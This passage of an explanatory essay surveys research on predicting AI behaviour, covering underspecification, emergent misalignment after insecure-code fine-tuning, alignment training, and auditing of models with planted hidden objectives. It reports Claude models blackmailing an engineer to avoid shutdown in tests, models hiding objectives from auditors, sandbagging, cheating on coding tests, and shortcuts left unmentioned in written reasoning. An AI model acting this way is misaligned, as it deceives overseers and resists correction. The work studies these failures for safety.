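For images, they trained 50 copies of a classifier called ResNet-50. They also took a larger model, BiT, which had already learned from 300 million images, and ran the final stage of its training 30 times separately. The table gives each group's average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

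| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

If the copies' scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 should be about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which is half a point on the standard test and 11 points on pixelated images. A copy's score on the standard test had no clear relationship to its scores on the distorted images, so the standard test was little use for choosing between copies.

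Most of the loss in accuracy, though, was common to every copy. All 50 lost more than half of their accuracy on pixelated images, and a tester could have discovered that by testing any one of them. Underspecification explains the differences between copies, which a tester can't find by testing only one.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from another way training data can mislead. One model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks were informative in the training data, so any model trained for the highest accuracy would learn to use them, whatever its seed. An underspecified procedure, by contrast, could have produced a better model with the same test score, but nothing in the procedure selects that model.

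The team also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again with different seeds, and tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies' performance varied more on these photographs than on the standard test. Two of the copies gave probabilities that were about equally trustworthy on every familiar camera, but on the new camera one copy's probabilities were clearly less trustworthy than the other's. A hospital that bought one of these two models would get the more or the less trustworthy one by chance.

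The developers choose the seed and can record it, but nobody knows how to predict from a seed whether the resulting model will work well on images from a new camera. To find out, the developers have to train the model and test it on photographs from that camera.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Language models can generalise from narrow training in much stranger ways. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples, to write code with security holes. Afterwards, the model gave disturbing answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. An extended version of the study appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

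*人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, a Japanese press summary from Nature Asia, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, which the original model rarely did. On a chosen set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. The 20% rate applies to those questions, not to everyday use. When asked for philosophical reflections, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice.

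Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. It differs from a jailbreak, which gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The fine-tuned model can still refuse directly harmful requests while its answers to open-ended questions get worse, according to the review of earlier work in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

According to Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post about later research, researchers asked AI safety experts in a preregistered survey whether narrow harmful training would cause broader misalignment, and the experts apparently failed to predict the result. The post gives no percentages, so it is unclear how wrong they were.

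Other teams soon reproduced the effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* describes cleaner versions in which the training data contain no code, only bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. The effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Even a rank-1 adapter, about the smallest addition engineers can make to a model's weights, produced it.

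One explanation resembles the one for CoinRun. A model that had learned "write insecure code" and a model that had learned "behave badly" would both do well on the fine-tuning examples. In the research that Intelligibberish summarises, the broad solution fitted the examples better than the narrow one and was less sensitive to small disturbances, so training tends to end up there. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer training towards a narrow solution by changing the learning schedule, but found no strong example of a run that fitted the data as well and stayed better aligned on other questions. The explanation accounts for why training favours the broad solution when both are available, but not for why "behave badly" is so easy for a language model to learn. How the behaviour spreads across tasks is still unclear, according to Nature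 Asia's English press release.

Misalignment after fine-tuning varies widely between questions, but it can be partly predicted. Zhang and colleagues did this by recording the original model's internal activity as it read each question, before any harmful training. A developer could use such a method to decide which questions to check first, though someone would still have to think of the questions.

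### Varying the training data

The most direct remedy is to add training examples where the intended goal and the alternatives lead to different behavior, as the examples with moved coins did. When such examples are rare, the training program can search for more of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes experiments in a maze where an agent must find a piece of cheese that is usually in the corner. In a small share of the levels, the cheese is elsewhere, and only these levels distinguish "find the cheese" from "go to the corner".

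The researchers compared two ways of choosing levels. Plain randomisation draws them in fixed proportions. The alternative uses an adversary, a program that favours levels with high regret, where the agent's reward falls furthest short of the best possible. An agent that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary picks those levels more often. In one set of experiments, the cheese in the rare levels could be anywhere within a square, and the researchers varied the square's size. Agents trained with plain randomisation scored low at every size. The adversarial methods raised the share of informative levels and, in some cases, reduced the failure.

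An adversary can only select from levels the generator can produce, so someone has to think of making the generator move the cheese. If the cheese is always in the corner, the agent's regret is low on every level, and the adversary has no high-regret levels to select more often.

ACE, a method from Armstrong and colleagues, requires less foresight but needs access to the new conditions. An agent first explored 50 levels with a moved coin, without reward. ACE compared what the agent saw there with the training levels and produced two candidate goals, roughly "reach the right-hand end" and "get the coin". A person then chose between them by looking at one picture for each. After more training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of new levels, compared with 59.13% before. An agent that pursued the average of both goals, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. ACE is proprietary,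 and the paper tests it on only one game.

### Detecting the unfamiliar

Developers can also assume that shifts will happen and try to detect them. A detector compares each new situation with the training data, and the system stops or asks for help when the two look too different. Detection would also help developers keep a system inside its validity envelope, because someone has to notice when it leaves.

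In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this on CoinRun. They trained one agent in the usual way and a second, the "expert", on levels with a moved coin. The first agent then played 1,000 moved-coin levels and could hand control to the expert for a step whenever a detector flagged the situation as unusual. Five detectors measured how unsure the agent was about its next action. Two more used a standard anomaly-detection method, one on the raw image and one on the agent's internal representation of it.

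All seven detectors improved on the agent playing alone. But asking for help at random moments worked significantly better than the five detectors based on the agent's uncertainty, and about as well as the other two. The agent was most often unsure after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin, when it had already made its mistake. It rarely asked for help when it came to the coin in the middle of a level, even though the coin's position was what had changed.

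Trinh and colleagues trained two detectors on the moved-coin levels to find out how much better a detector could be, though a real developer could not do this in advance. The detector that received the raw image triggered a help request 11.4% of the time when a coin was in view and never when there was none. The one that received the agent's internal representation triggered a request 6.1% of the time with a coin in view and 13.4% without. It had learned to request help near ledges instead, which was useful because many coins lay on them. The agent never needed to detect the coin during training, and Trinh and colleagues conclude that its internal state probably does not represent the coin at all.

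Developers can control how often a detector raises a false alarm but not how often it misses an unfamiliar situation. If they set the threshold so that 5% of training situations trigger it, the false alarm rate will stay at 5% as long as conditions stay the same. The miss rate depends on how unfamiliar situations score, and the training data contain no information about that. If a shift changes only features that the detector ignores, the detector will let 95% of the new situations through, just as it does with familiar ones. The CoinRun results come close to this. When Trinh and colleagues set a threshold at a given percentage of training situations, the agent asked for help in very nearly that percentage of steps in levels with a moved coin, so its measures of uncertainty barely distinguished those levels from the training levels.

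Shah and colleagues mention a more general obstacle, the no-free-lunch theorem. Roughly, no learning method does well in every possible world, so complete robustness can't be guaranteed. Any guarantee must rest on assumptions about which shifts can occur.

### Predicting performance from what a task demands

A forecaster can sometimes predict how a system will do on a task that nobody has tried by rating what the task demands. Somebody, or another model, scores many known tasks on scales such as the amount of reasoning or specialist knowledge they need. The forecaster then works out how the system's success rate falls as the demands rise, rates the new task, and reads off a prediction. A simple version with one scale is

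P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(a − d)))

where d is the task's demand, a is the system's ability on the same scale, and k sets how abruptly success turns into failure. With a = 3 and k = 2, the forecast is 88% for a task rated 2, 50% for a task rated 3 and 12% for a task rated 4. The best forecasts for the AnimalAI Olympics used task features in a similar way.

Such a method can handle new combinations of familiar demands, but it is much weaker when the new task differs in a way that nobody rated. If a forecaster rated CoinRun levels by the number of monsters and the width of the gaps, a level would get the same ratings, and therefore the same forecast, wherever the coin was. Adding a scale for the distance between the coin and the end wall would not help a forecaster who had only the original levels, because the distance is zero in all of them and the forecaster could not tell whether it matters.

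### Alignment training that transfers

Developers can try to train a model to generalise well instead of forecasting how it will generalise. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's attempts to do this, which were prompted by a distribution shift. Anthropic had used mostly ordinary chats to train the Claude 4 models to behave well. When testers put the models in charge of software tools in a fictional company, the models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers attribute this mainly to gaps in the safety training, which had not covered acting through tools.

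The researchers first tried the obvious fix of training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in dilemmas much like the test. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a dataset nearly three times as large lowered it to about 1%.

Surprisingly, 3 million tokens of data less similar to the test worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. In the smaller dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model has no decision of its own to make and no tools to use. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

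Training on documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though these texts looked nothing like the test.

Training on dilemmas similar to the test transferred less well. It improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training data. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it removes little misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect.

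So some alignment training transfers widely and some does not, and we don't yet know how to tell which in advance. Kutasov and colleagues theorize that explaining the reasons for good behaviour works better than demonstrating it. But they arrived at this theory by trying many datasets, and they describe several of their best results as surprising. Picking the dataset with the best test score also tends to overstate how good that dataset is. The advice dataset also did best on a broader automated assessment, though, so its success is less likely to be luck.

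Emergent misalignment makes forecasting even harder. Narrow training on insecure code changed a model's answers to questions about philosophy, while 10,000 examples of good behaviour barely changed its behaviour in nearly identical dilemmas. Evidently, people can't reliably tell from looking at a dataset how widely training on it will change a model's behaviour.

### Shifts that nobody listed

For a shift that somebody can describe, developers can build a test. They can pixelate the images, buy the new camera or move the coin, and then measure the failure rate with error bars. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, recommend such stress tests for any system meant for real use. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of use that fall under each listed condition, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the measured failure rates, the overall failure rate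 is

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_u·f_u

The last term stands for conditions that nobody listed. Suppose that 90% of a clinic's photographs come from familiar cameras, on which the model has a 5% error rate, and 9% come from a new camera that the developers have tested, on which it has a 12% error rate. These add 4.5 and about 1.1 percentage points to the total error rate. The remaining 1% of photographs are unusual in ways that nobody foresaw. The model could get anywhere from none to all of them wrong, so the total is between about 5.6% and 6.6%.

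That range looks reassuringly narrow, but only because the example assumes that w_u is 1%. In practice nobody has measured it. More photographs from the known cameras would make f₁ and f₂ more precise and leave w_u and f_u exactly where they were. The uncertainty is epistemic, and a single photograph of the right kind might remove much of it, but nobody knows which kind that is. (A model that recognises tests creates an especially awkward shift of this sort, because any test that developers build to measure it may be one the model recognises.)

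Statisticians can use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how much is still unseen. If a log of 2,000 incidents contains six kinds that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 6/2,000, or 0.3%. The estimate can be quite accurate when future incidents arise in the same way as past ones, but under a distribution shift they don't. D'Amour and Heller point out that the world and what people require of a system are constantly changing, so even a good set of stress tests needs regular revision.

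The harm from an unlisted failure has no obvious limit either. A classifier shown an unusual photograph gives one wrong answer, but an agent that keeps its skills and pursues the wrong goal may continue competently until somebody notices. Testers can check for this failure only in conditions they have thought of, which is a reason to look for the goal inside the model instead.

Emergent misalignment was an unknown effect of fine-tuning until Betley and colleagues came across it. Developers who fine-tune a model on code can now also ask it about philosophy and measure how often its answers go wrong. The discovery does not show how many other effects are still unknown.

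## Opaque learned internals: auditing a model with a hidden objective

If a model has learned the wrong goal, something in its weights must produce the resulting behaviour. Someone studying the model has every weight and can repeat the computation exactly. They lack only an understanding of it, whereas someone watching a pinball doesn't know its exact position.

A network small enough to write on one line illustrates the problem:

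output = max(0, x + y) − 2·max(0, x + y − 1)

Every weight in this network is visible, but most people need a moment to work out its rule. When x and y are each 0 or 1, it outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Testing all four combinations confirms this. A version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that researchers often use to practise audits has 70 billion weights. Reading them at one per second would take more than 2,000 years and still wouldn't reveal what rule they follow.

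To find out whether their methods work, researchers plant a rule in a model themselves and have somebody else look for it.

### A model trained to please its grader

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this kind at Anthropic, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The objective they planted was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit those mistakes instead of helping the user.

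Marks and colleagues planted the objective in three steps.

1. They trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the biases in its answers.
3. They trained it to keep the objective secret when questioned.

The model also exploited the other five biases, which it had read about but never practised exploiting. It had apparently learned something like "do whatever reward models rate highly" rather than 47 separate habits. An auditor who knew only about those habits could not predict what the model would do after reading about a new bias.

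Four teams that knew none of this then had three days to investigate. Three of them could inspect the weights and search the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders (an interpretability tool), prompts designed to trick the model, and searches of the training data.

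The result does not show how much interpretability contributed, because the losing team lacked both the weights and the training data. Also, no team could repeat the audit once it knew the answer.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning because the model represents concepts by combinations of numbers, and it can represent more concepts than the list has numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to split the activations into their component concepts, or features.

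Suppose that the list has only two numbers and the model uses three concepts, each with its own direction:

| Concept | Direction |
|---|---|
| Cooking | (1, 0) |
| Medicine | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Reward models | (−0.5, −0.87) |

The first number changes whenever any of the concepts is present, so you can't tell from that number alone which ones are present. The autoencoder separates the concepts.

1. It compares the activation with each direction by multiplying the first numbers together, multiplying the second numbers together and adding the results. It replaces any negative total with zero. For the activation (−1, 1.73), cooking comes to −1, medicine to 2 and reward models to −1, so the feature scores are 0, 2 and 0.
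2. It rebuilds the activation by multiplying each direction by its score and adding them up. Here that gives 2 × (−0.5, 0.87), or (−1, 1.74), which is almost exactly the original.
3. Nobody knows the directions in advance, so training has to find them. It starts from random directions and adjusts them to make the following quantity small:

   |a − â|² + λ·Σf

Here a is the original activation, â is the rebuilt one, and Σf is the sum of the feature scores. The penalty λ pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from few features, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse.
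4. Training doesn't name the directions it produces, so a person or a language model looks at the texts on which a feature scores highest and guesses what they have in common.

The method can go wrong even in this tiny example. If cooking and medicine are both present at a strength of 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the autoencoder scores each at only 0.5. The method works best when few concepts are active at once. The labels are guesses and may be wrong or too broad.

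A real autoencoder has thousands of features, so an auditor needs a way to choose which to examine. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) score each feature by multiplying its average activation on the text under study by ln(1/d), where d is the share of all tokens on which the feature is active. A feature active on half of all tokens, with an average activation of 4, scores 2.8. A feature active on only one token in 10,000 scores 9.2, even if its average activation is 1. The ranking therefore favours features that are active in the text under study but rarely active in general.

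### What looking inside added

Researchers can repeat a game with AI auditors as often as they like, since each run starts with no memory of the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that played the Marks game with chat, training-data search and interpretability tools, and found the objective in 13% of runs. The agent's main weakness was sticking to early guesses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. In one run, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by talking to the model.

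Anthropic concluded that interpretability and training-data search were both key to winning. But it developed and tested the agent on the same game, which may have inflated the success rates. Searching the data also worked unusually well here because the researchers had planted the objective by writing training documents about it.

Cywiński and colleagues compared methods more directly. They trained three kinds of model, each with a secret: a word it hinted at, an encoded instruction it followed, or the user's gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret with the help of one method at a time.

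The most effective methods did not require access to the model's internals. In prefilling, for example, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and lets the model continue. This and a similar method, in which the model writes the user's next message, succeeded more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender. For the secret word, almost no method worked when the auditor asked directly.

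Interpretability tools also helped with the instruction and the gender, but not as much. A model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it, so its activations may contain no trace of the secret when it refuses. The tools worked better on ordinary requests, where the model needed the secret to answer. As a check, the researchers applied the same tools to the original models, which had no secret, and generally found no benefit.

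In an earlier draft of the study, interpretability seemed much better at finding the secret word because the training data was so narrow that the secret affected the model's activations even when it was irrelevant. Cywiński and colleagues corrected this by adding at least ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. How easily an auditor finds a planted secret therefore depends partly on the training data used to plant it.

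### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test to allow for this. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, such as flattering the user, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests. They trained four versions of the model for each behaviour, using either documents describing the behaviour or example conversations, followed by either weaker or stronger training against confessing.

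An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, automated | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, automated | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, automated | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
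| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. "Automated" means another language model wrote many varied prompts for the auditor. Without that help, the three methods were no better than ordinary chat, mostly because the auditor used them too little or used them badly.

Steering, the only method in the table that uses internals, adds a chosen direction to the model's activations. Here the direction was supposed to make the model more honest, but it often made the model report faults it did not have, and the auditor wasted time on them.

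Whether the five interpretability tools helped depended on how the model had been trained. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training. They lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger secrecy training. Averaged over all tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest version of the model to 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which version is most like a model that has acquired a goal by accident.

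A sparse autoencoder helped the auditor with one model, whose answers were sceptical of AI regulation only when they discussed specific laws. With ordinary chat, the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, the auditor noticed features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. With automated prefilling, it succeeded in 15.

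In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder gave the auditor a good clue by identifying features related to competitive programming. But the auditor did not consider that the model might be cheating, so it asked only general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior.

Newer tools make the clues easier to use by translating activations into sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, found that it matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing tests. In the AI regulation case, it led the auditor to the answer in 14 of 16 runs. An oracle can be wrong, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that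 current ones do not give auditors the reliable confidence estimates they need. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training can leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces the natural language autoencoder. One part of it describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description, which partly checks whether the description is accurate. Anthropic reports that in an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents without it and could succeed without the training data. This is better evidence for interpretability than the original auditing game, where the winners had access to both the model's internals and its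 training data.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to describe their own behaviour. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model, then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, that made each copy describe the behaviour planted in it. With the adapter added to models not used in its training, the auditor succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs, compared with 44% for the best interpretability tool they tested and 53% for the best other tool. Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for text completion, so the adapter's lead may be smaller.

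Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on an open copy of the model from the Marks game. With the adapter, the model's answers revealed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without it, but never mentioned the objective behind them. Someone with that list could predict those 16 biases, but would have no reason to expect the model to adopt a newly described one.

Models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities, are harder still to audit. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team tried to pick out such models. Sparse autoencoders looked promising only after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging. According to Shenoy and colleagues, none of the ten detection methods in that study was reliable. With their own adapter, two sandbagging models reported something like sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, compared with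 15.8% for other models. If one model in 100 sandbags, a single such answer raises the probability that a model is sandbagging from 1% to only about 2%.

### Predicting a change of character from training data

An audit usually explains a behaviour a model already has, but persona vectors can help forecast a behaviour before training creates it. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in *Persona Vectors* (2025), studying traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up.

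To find the vector for flattery, researchers have a model answer the same questions under two sets of instructions, one that encourages flattery and one that discourages it. They average the activations for each set of answers and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, v, along which the activations move when the model flatters.

The forecast takes a set of examples that a developer plans to train on. Each has a prompt x and a target answer y. The researchers also record y′, the answer the model gives to x before any training, and calculate

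ΔP = average of [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v

where a is the activation averaged over an answer and v has length 1. The measure, called the projection difference, is large when the training answers lie further along the flattery direction than the model's own answers. Subtracting the model's own answer matters because an example that it would have produced anyway can't teach it much.

Suppose each activation has two numbers and v is (0.6, 0.8). In one example, the target answer has the activation (3, 4), which lies 5 units along v, and the model's own answer has (2, 1), which lies 2 units along it. The difference is 3. If a second example has a difference of 0.4, the average is 1.7, so we can forecast, before doing any training, that training will make the model more flattering.

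Chen and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning models on many datasets and then scoring their behaviour. The shift in a model's activations along a persona vector, measured after training, correlated with the strength of the trait at between 0.76 and 0.97, so it accounted for roughly 58% to 94% of the variation. The projection difference, which is available before training, also correlated strongly with the later behaviour.

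The measure can flag individual examples and whole datasets. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that the measure catches harmful examples that language-model filters miss. A developer could use it to look for some of the surprises that narrow fine-tuning causes, such as emergent misalignment. But it forecasts only traits that somebody has named, and a correlation is better for ranking datasets than for predicting how often a model will misbehave.

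Researchers are also trying to forecast the effects of steering. Adding one direction to a model's activations can change behaviours that nobody meant to change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) predicts the effect of steering direction v_i on behaviour j as

M_ij = (W·v_i) · r_j

Here W estimates how the added direction changes by the time it reaches a later layer, and r_j is the direction that indicates behaviour j at that layer. Both come from ordinary runs of the model, so the forecast can be made before anyone steers it.

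### Written reasoning as a second window

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is much easier to read than activations, and developers often have another language model check it for signs of trouble. But the written reasoning is also an output, so training can change what a model writes there without changing what it does.

The reasoning can also leave out what determined the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it relied on in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

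Training can make such omissions more common. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut means earning a high score without doing the task properly. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

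The passage of Google's full safety report that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* makes the result look worse. The 61% is the fall in the frequency of words related to shortcuts, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. Somebody who only counted words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

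The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The UK AI Security Institute has found that visible reasoning is becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening.

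### What mathematics rules out

Reading a model's activations and reasoning gives evidence about it, but a proof could settle a question about the model for every input. Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, does not rule out such a proof for a particular model. It rules out a single procedure that works for every possible program, when the question is about what a program computes and the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

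If a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print the word "attack", it could also be used to tell whether any program P ever finishes. We could write a new program that runs P silently and prints "attack" if P finishes, then run the checker on the new program. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether a program finishes for all programs, so the checker cannot exist.

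The theorem still allows proofs about a particular neural network. It rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but people often prove things about individual programs. It also relies on programs that may run forever with unlimited memory, whereas a network performs a fixed number of operations for each token. If the length of the text is limited, the number of possible inputs is finite, and in principle someone could try them all. In practice there are too many, since 100,000 possible tokens allow 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 tokens.

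A proof can cover all the inputs without trying each one. We can use the two-input network again to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x and y are any numbers between 0 and 1. Since x + y is never negative, the first max(0, …) equals x + y. That leaves two cases.

- If x + y is below 1, the second max(0, …) is zero, and the output is x + y, which is below 1.
- If x + y is at least 1, the output is x + y − 2(x + y − 1), or 2 − (x + y), which is at most 1.

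Two cases cover infinitely many inputs, but a network with n max(0, …) terms may have up to 2^n cases, because each term can be either zero or positive. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying such networks is NP-complete, which means that every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case.

This is difficult because these networks can compute logical operations. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y) computes "or", since it equals 1 when x or y is 1 and 0 when neither is. With similar pieces for "and" and "not", a network could encode any logic puzzle. Finding out whether the network can ever output 1 would then mean solving the puzzle.

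Many networks are easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 of these max operations. That allows up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90, but their program could dismiss huge numbers of them at once. Large language models have vastly more of these operations, and more complicated ones.

A faster solver would not remove another obstacle, which is that a proof needs an exact statement to prove. "The output never exceeds 1" is exact, but nobody has a mathematical definition of "this model has no hidden objective". (The AI systems that now write machine-checked proofs need an exact statement too.)

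### How much a clean audit rules out

The uncertainty that comes from unreadable internals is epistemic. In principle, people can remove all of it, but researchers have so far removed only part.

AuditBench allows a rough estimate of how much. Suppose one model in ten has a harmful hidden behaviour and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds 58% of such behaviours, the success rate of the best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' table, a model that passes the audit still has a 4.5% chance of having one. If the auditor finds 22.2%, the average for the hardest models, the chance is 8%, compared with 10% before the audit.

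More capable auditors than Claude Haiku 4.5 now exist and would probably do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually in ordinary training. Nobody has a complete list of the behaviours that develop gradually, so nobody can calculate how many of them an audit misses.

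## Capability beyond the observer's: chess engines and machine-written proofs

IBM's engineers wrote the rules for Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and could read every line of its code. They still couldn't predict its next move, because it examined about 200 million positions a second and played far better than they did.

### Predicting a move and playing it

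Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, met the same difficulty when he wanted to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell turned down a similar attempt, telling Vinge that he couldn't write it and neither could anyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, later developed the idea into an argument about machines. The Arbital encyclopedia entry *Vinge's Principle* gives the chess version in four steps.

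1. Suppose that somebody can always name an engine's next move before the engine plays it.
2. That person can play the named move in a game of their own.
3. They therefore play at least as well as the engine.
4. But they are a weaker player than the engine, so they can't always name its next move.

When Deep Blue's programmers built a chess player stronger than themselves, they gave up the ability to predict its moves but could still predict the results of its games. The more they trusted the program's strength, the more confident they could be that it would win, even as they became less sure of its next move. Arbital calls this combination Vingean uncertainty.

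Someone can be unsure of every move and still be sure of where the moves lead. Suppose a game has ten turns, with two possible moves, A and B, at each turn. One keeps a winning position and the other throws it away. If you are 80% confident that A is the right move, and your confidence is well judged, you should expect an engine that always finds the right move to play A with a probability of 80%.

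If a program that picks A at random 80% of the time replaced the engine, your forecast of the next move would stay the same. But the random program is right on only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of turns, so its probability of being right on all ten is 0.68¹⁰, or about 2%, while the engine is always right on all ten. If the engine plays B, you should conclude that you misjudged the position, but if the random program plays B, you should still be 80% confident that it has blundered. Your uncertainty about the engine is epistemic, like the uncertainty about the trick coin, while the random program's choice is a matter of chance.

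### Half the moves, 99% of the points

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has the rating R_A and player B the rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. With equal ratings, the expected score is 0.5. A 400-point advantage makes the exponent −1, so E = 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. An 800-point advantage makes it −2, so E = 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. If the weaker player never wins, that means 98 wins and 2 draws in 100 games.

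The best human chess players are rated a little above 2800, and the best engines are rated about 3600 on separate lists. The two scales don't match exactly, but an 800-point gap is a fair guess. Anyone who knows the rating formula can therefore, even without knowing the rules of chess, forecast the result of a match between a top player and a top engine almost perfectly.

Forecasts of single moves are much worse, but still often right. Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth, in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), compared many tournament moves with an engine's first choice. Players rated around 2700 chose the same move a little over half the time. They were trying to win rather than to predict the engine's move, but a strong player's own choice is a natural guess. If the rate is 55% and each move is independent, the chance of matching the engine on 40 moves in a row is 0.55⁴⁰, about one in 24 billion.

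### Testing the four steps

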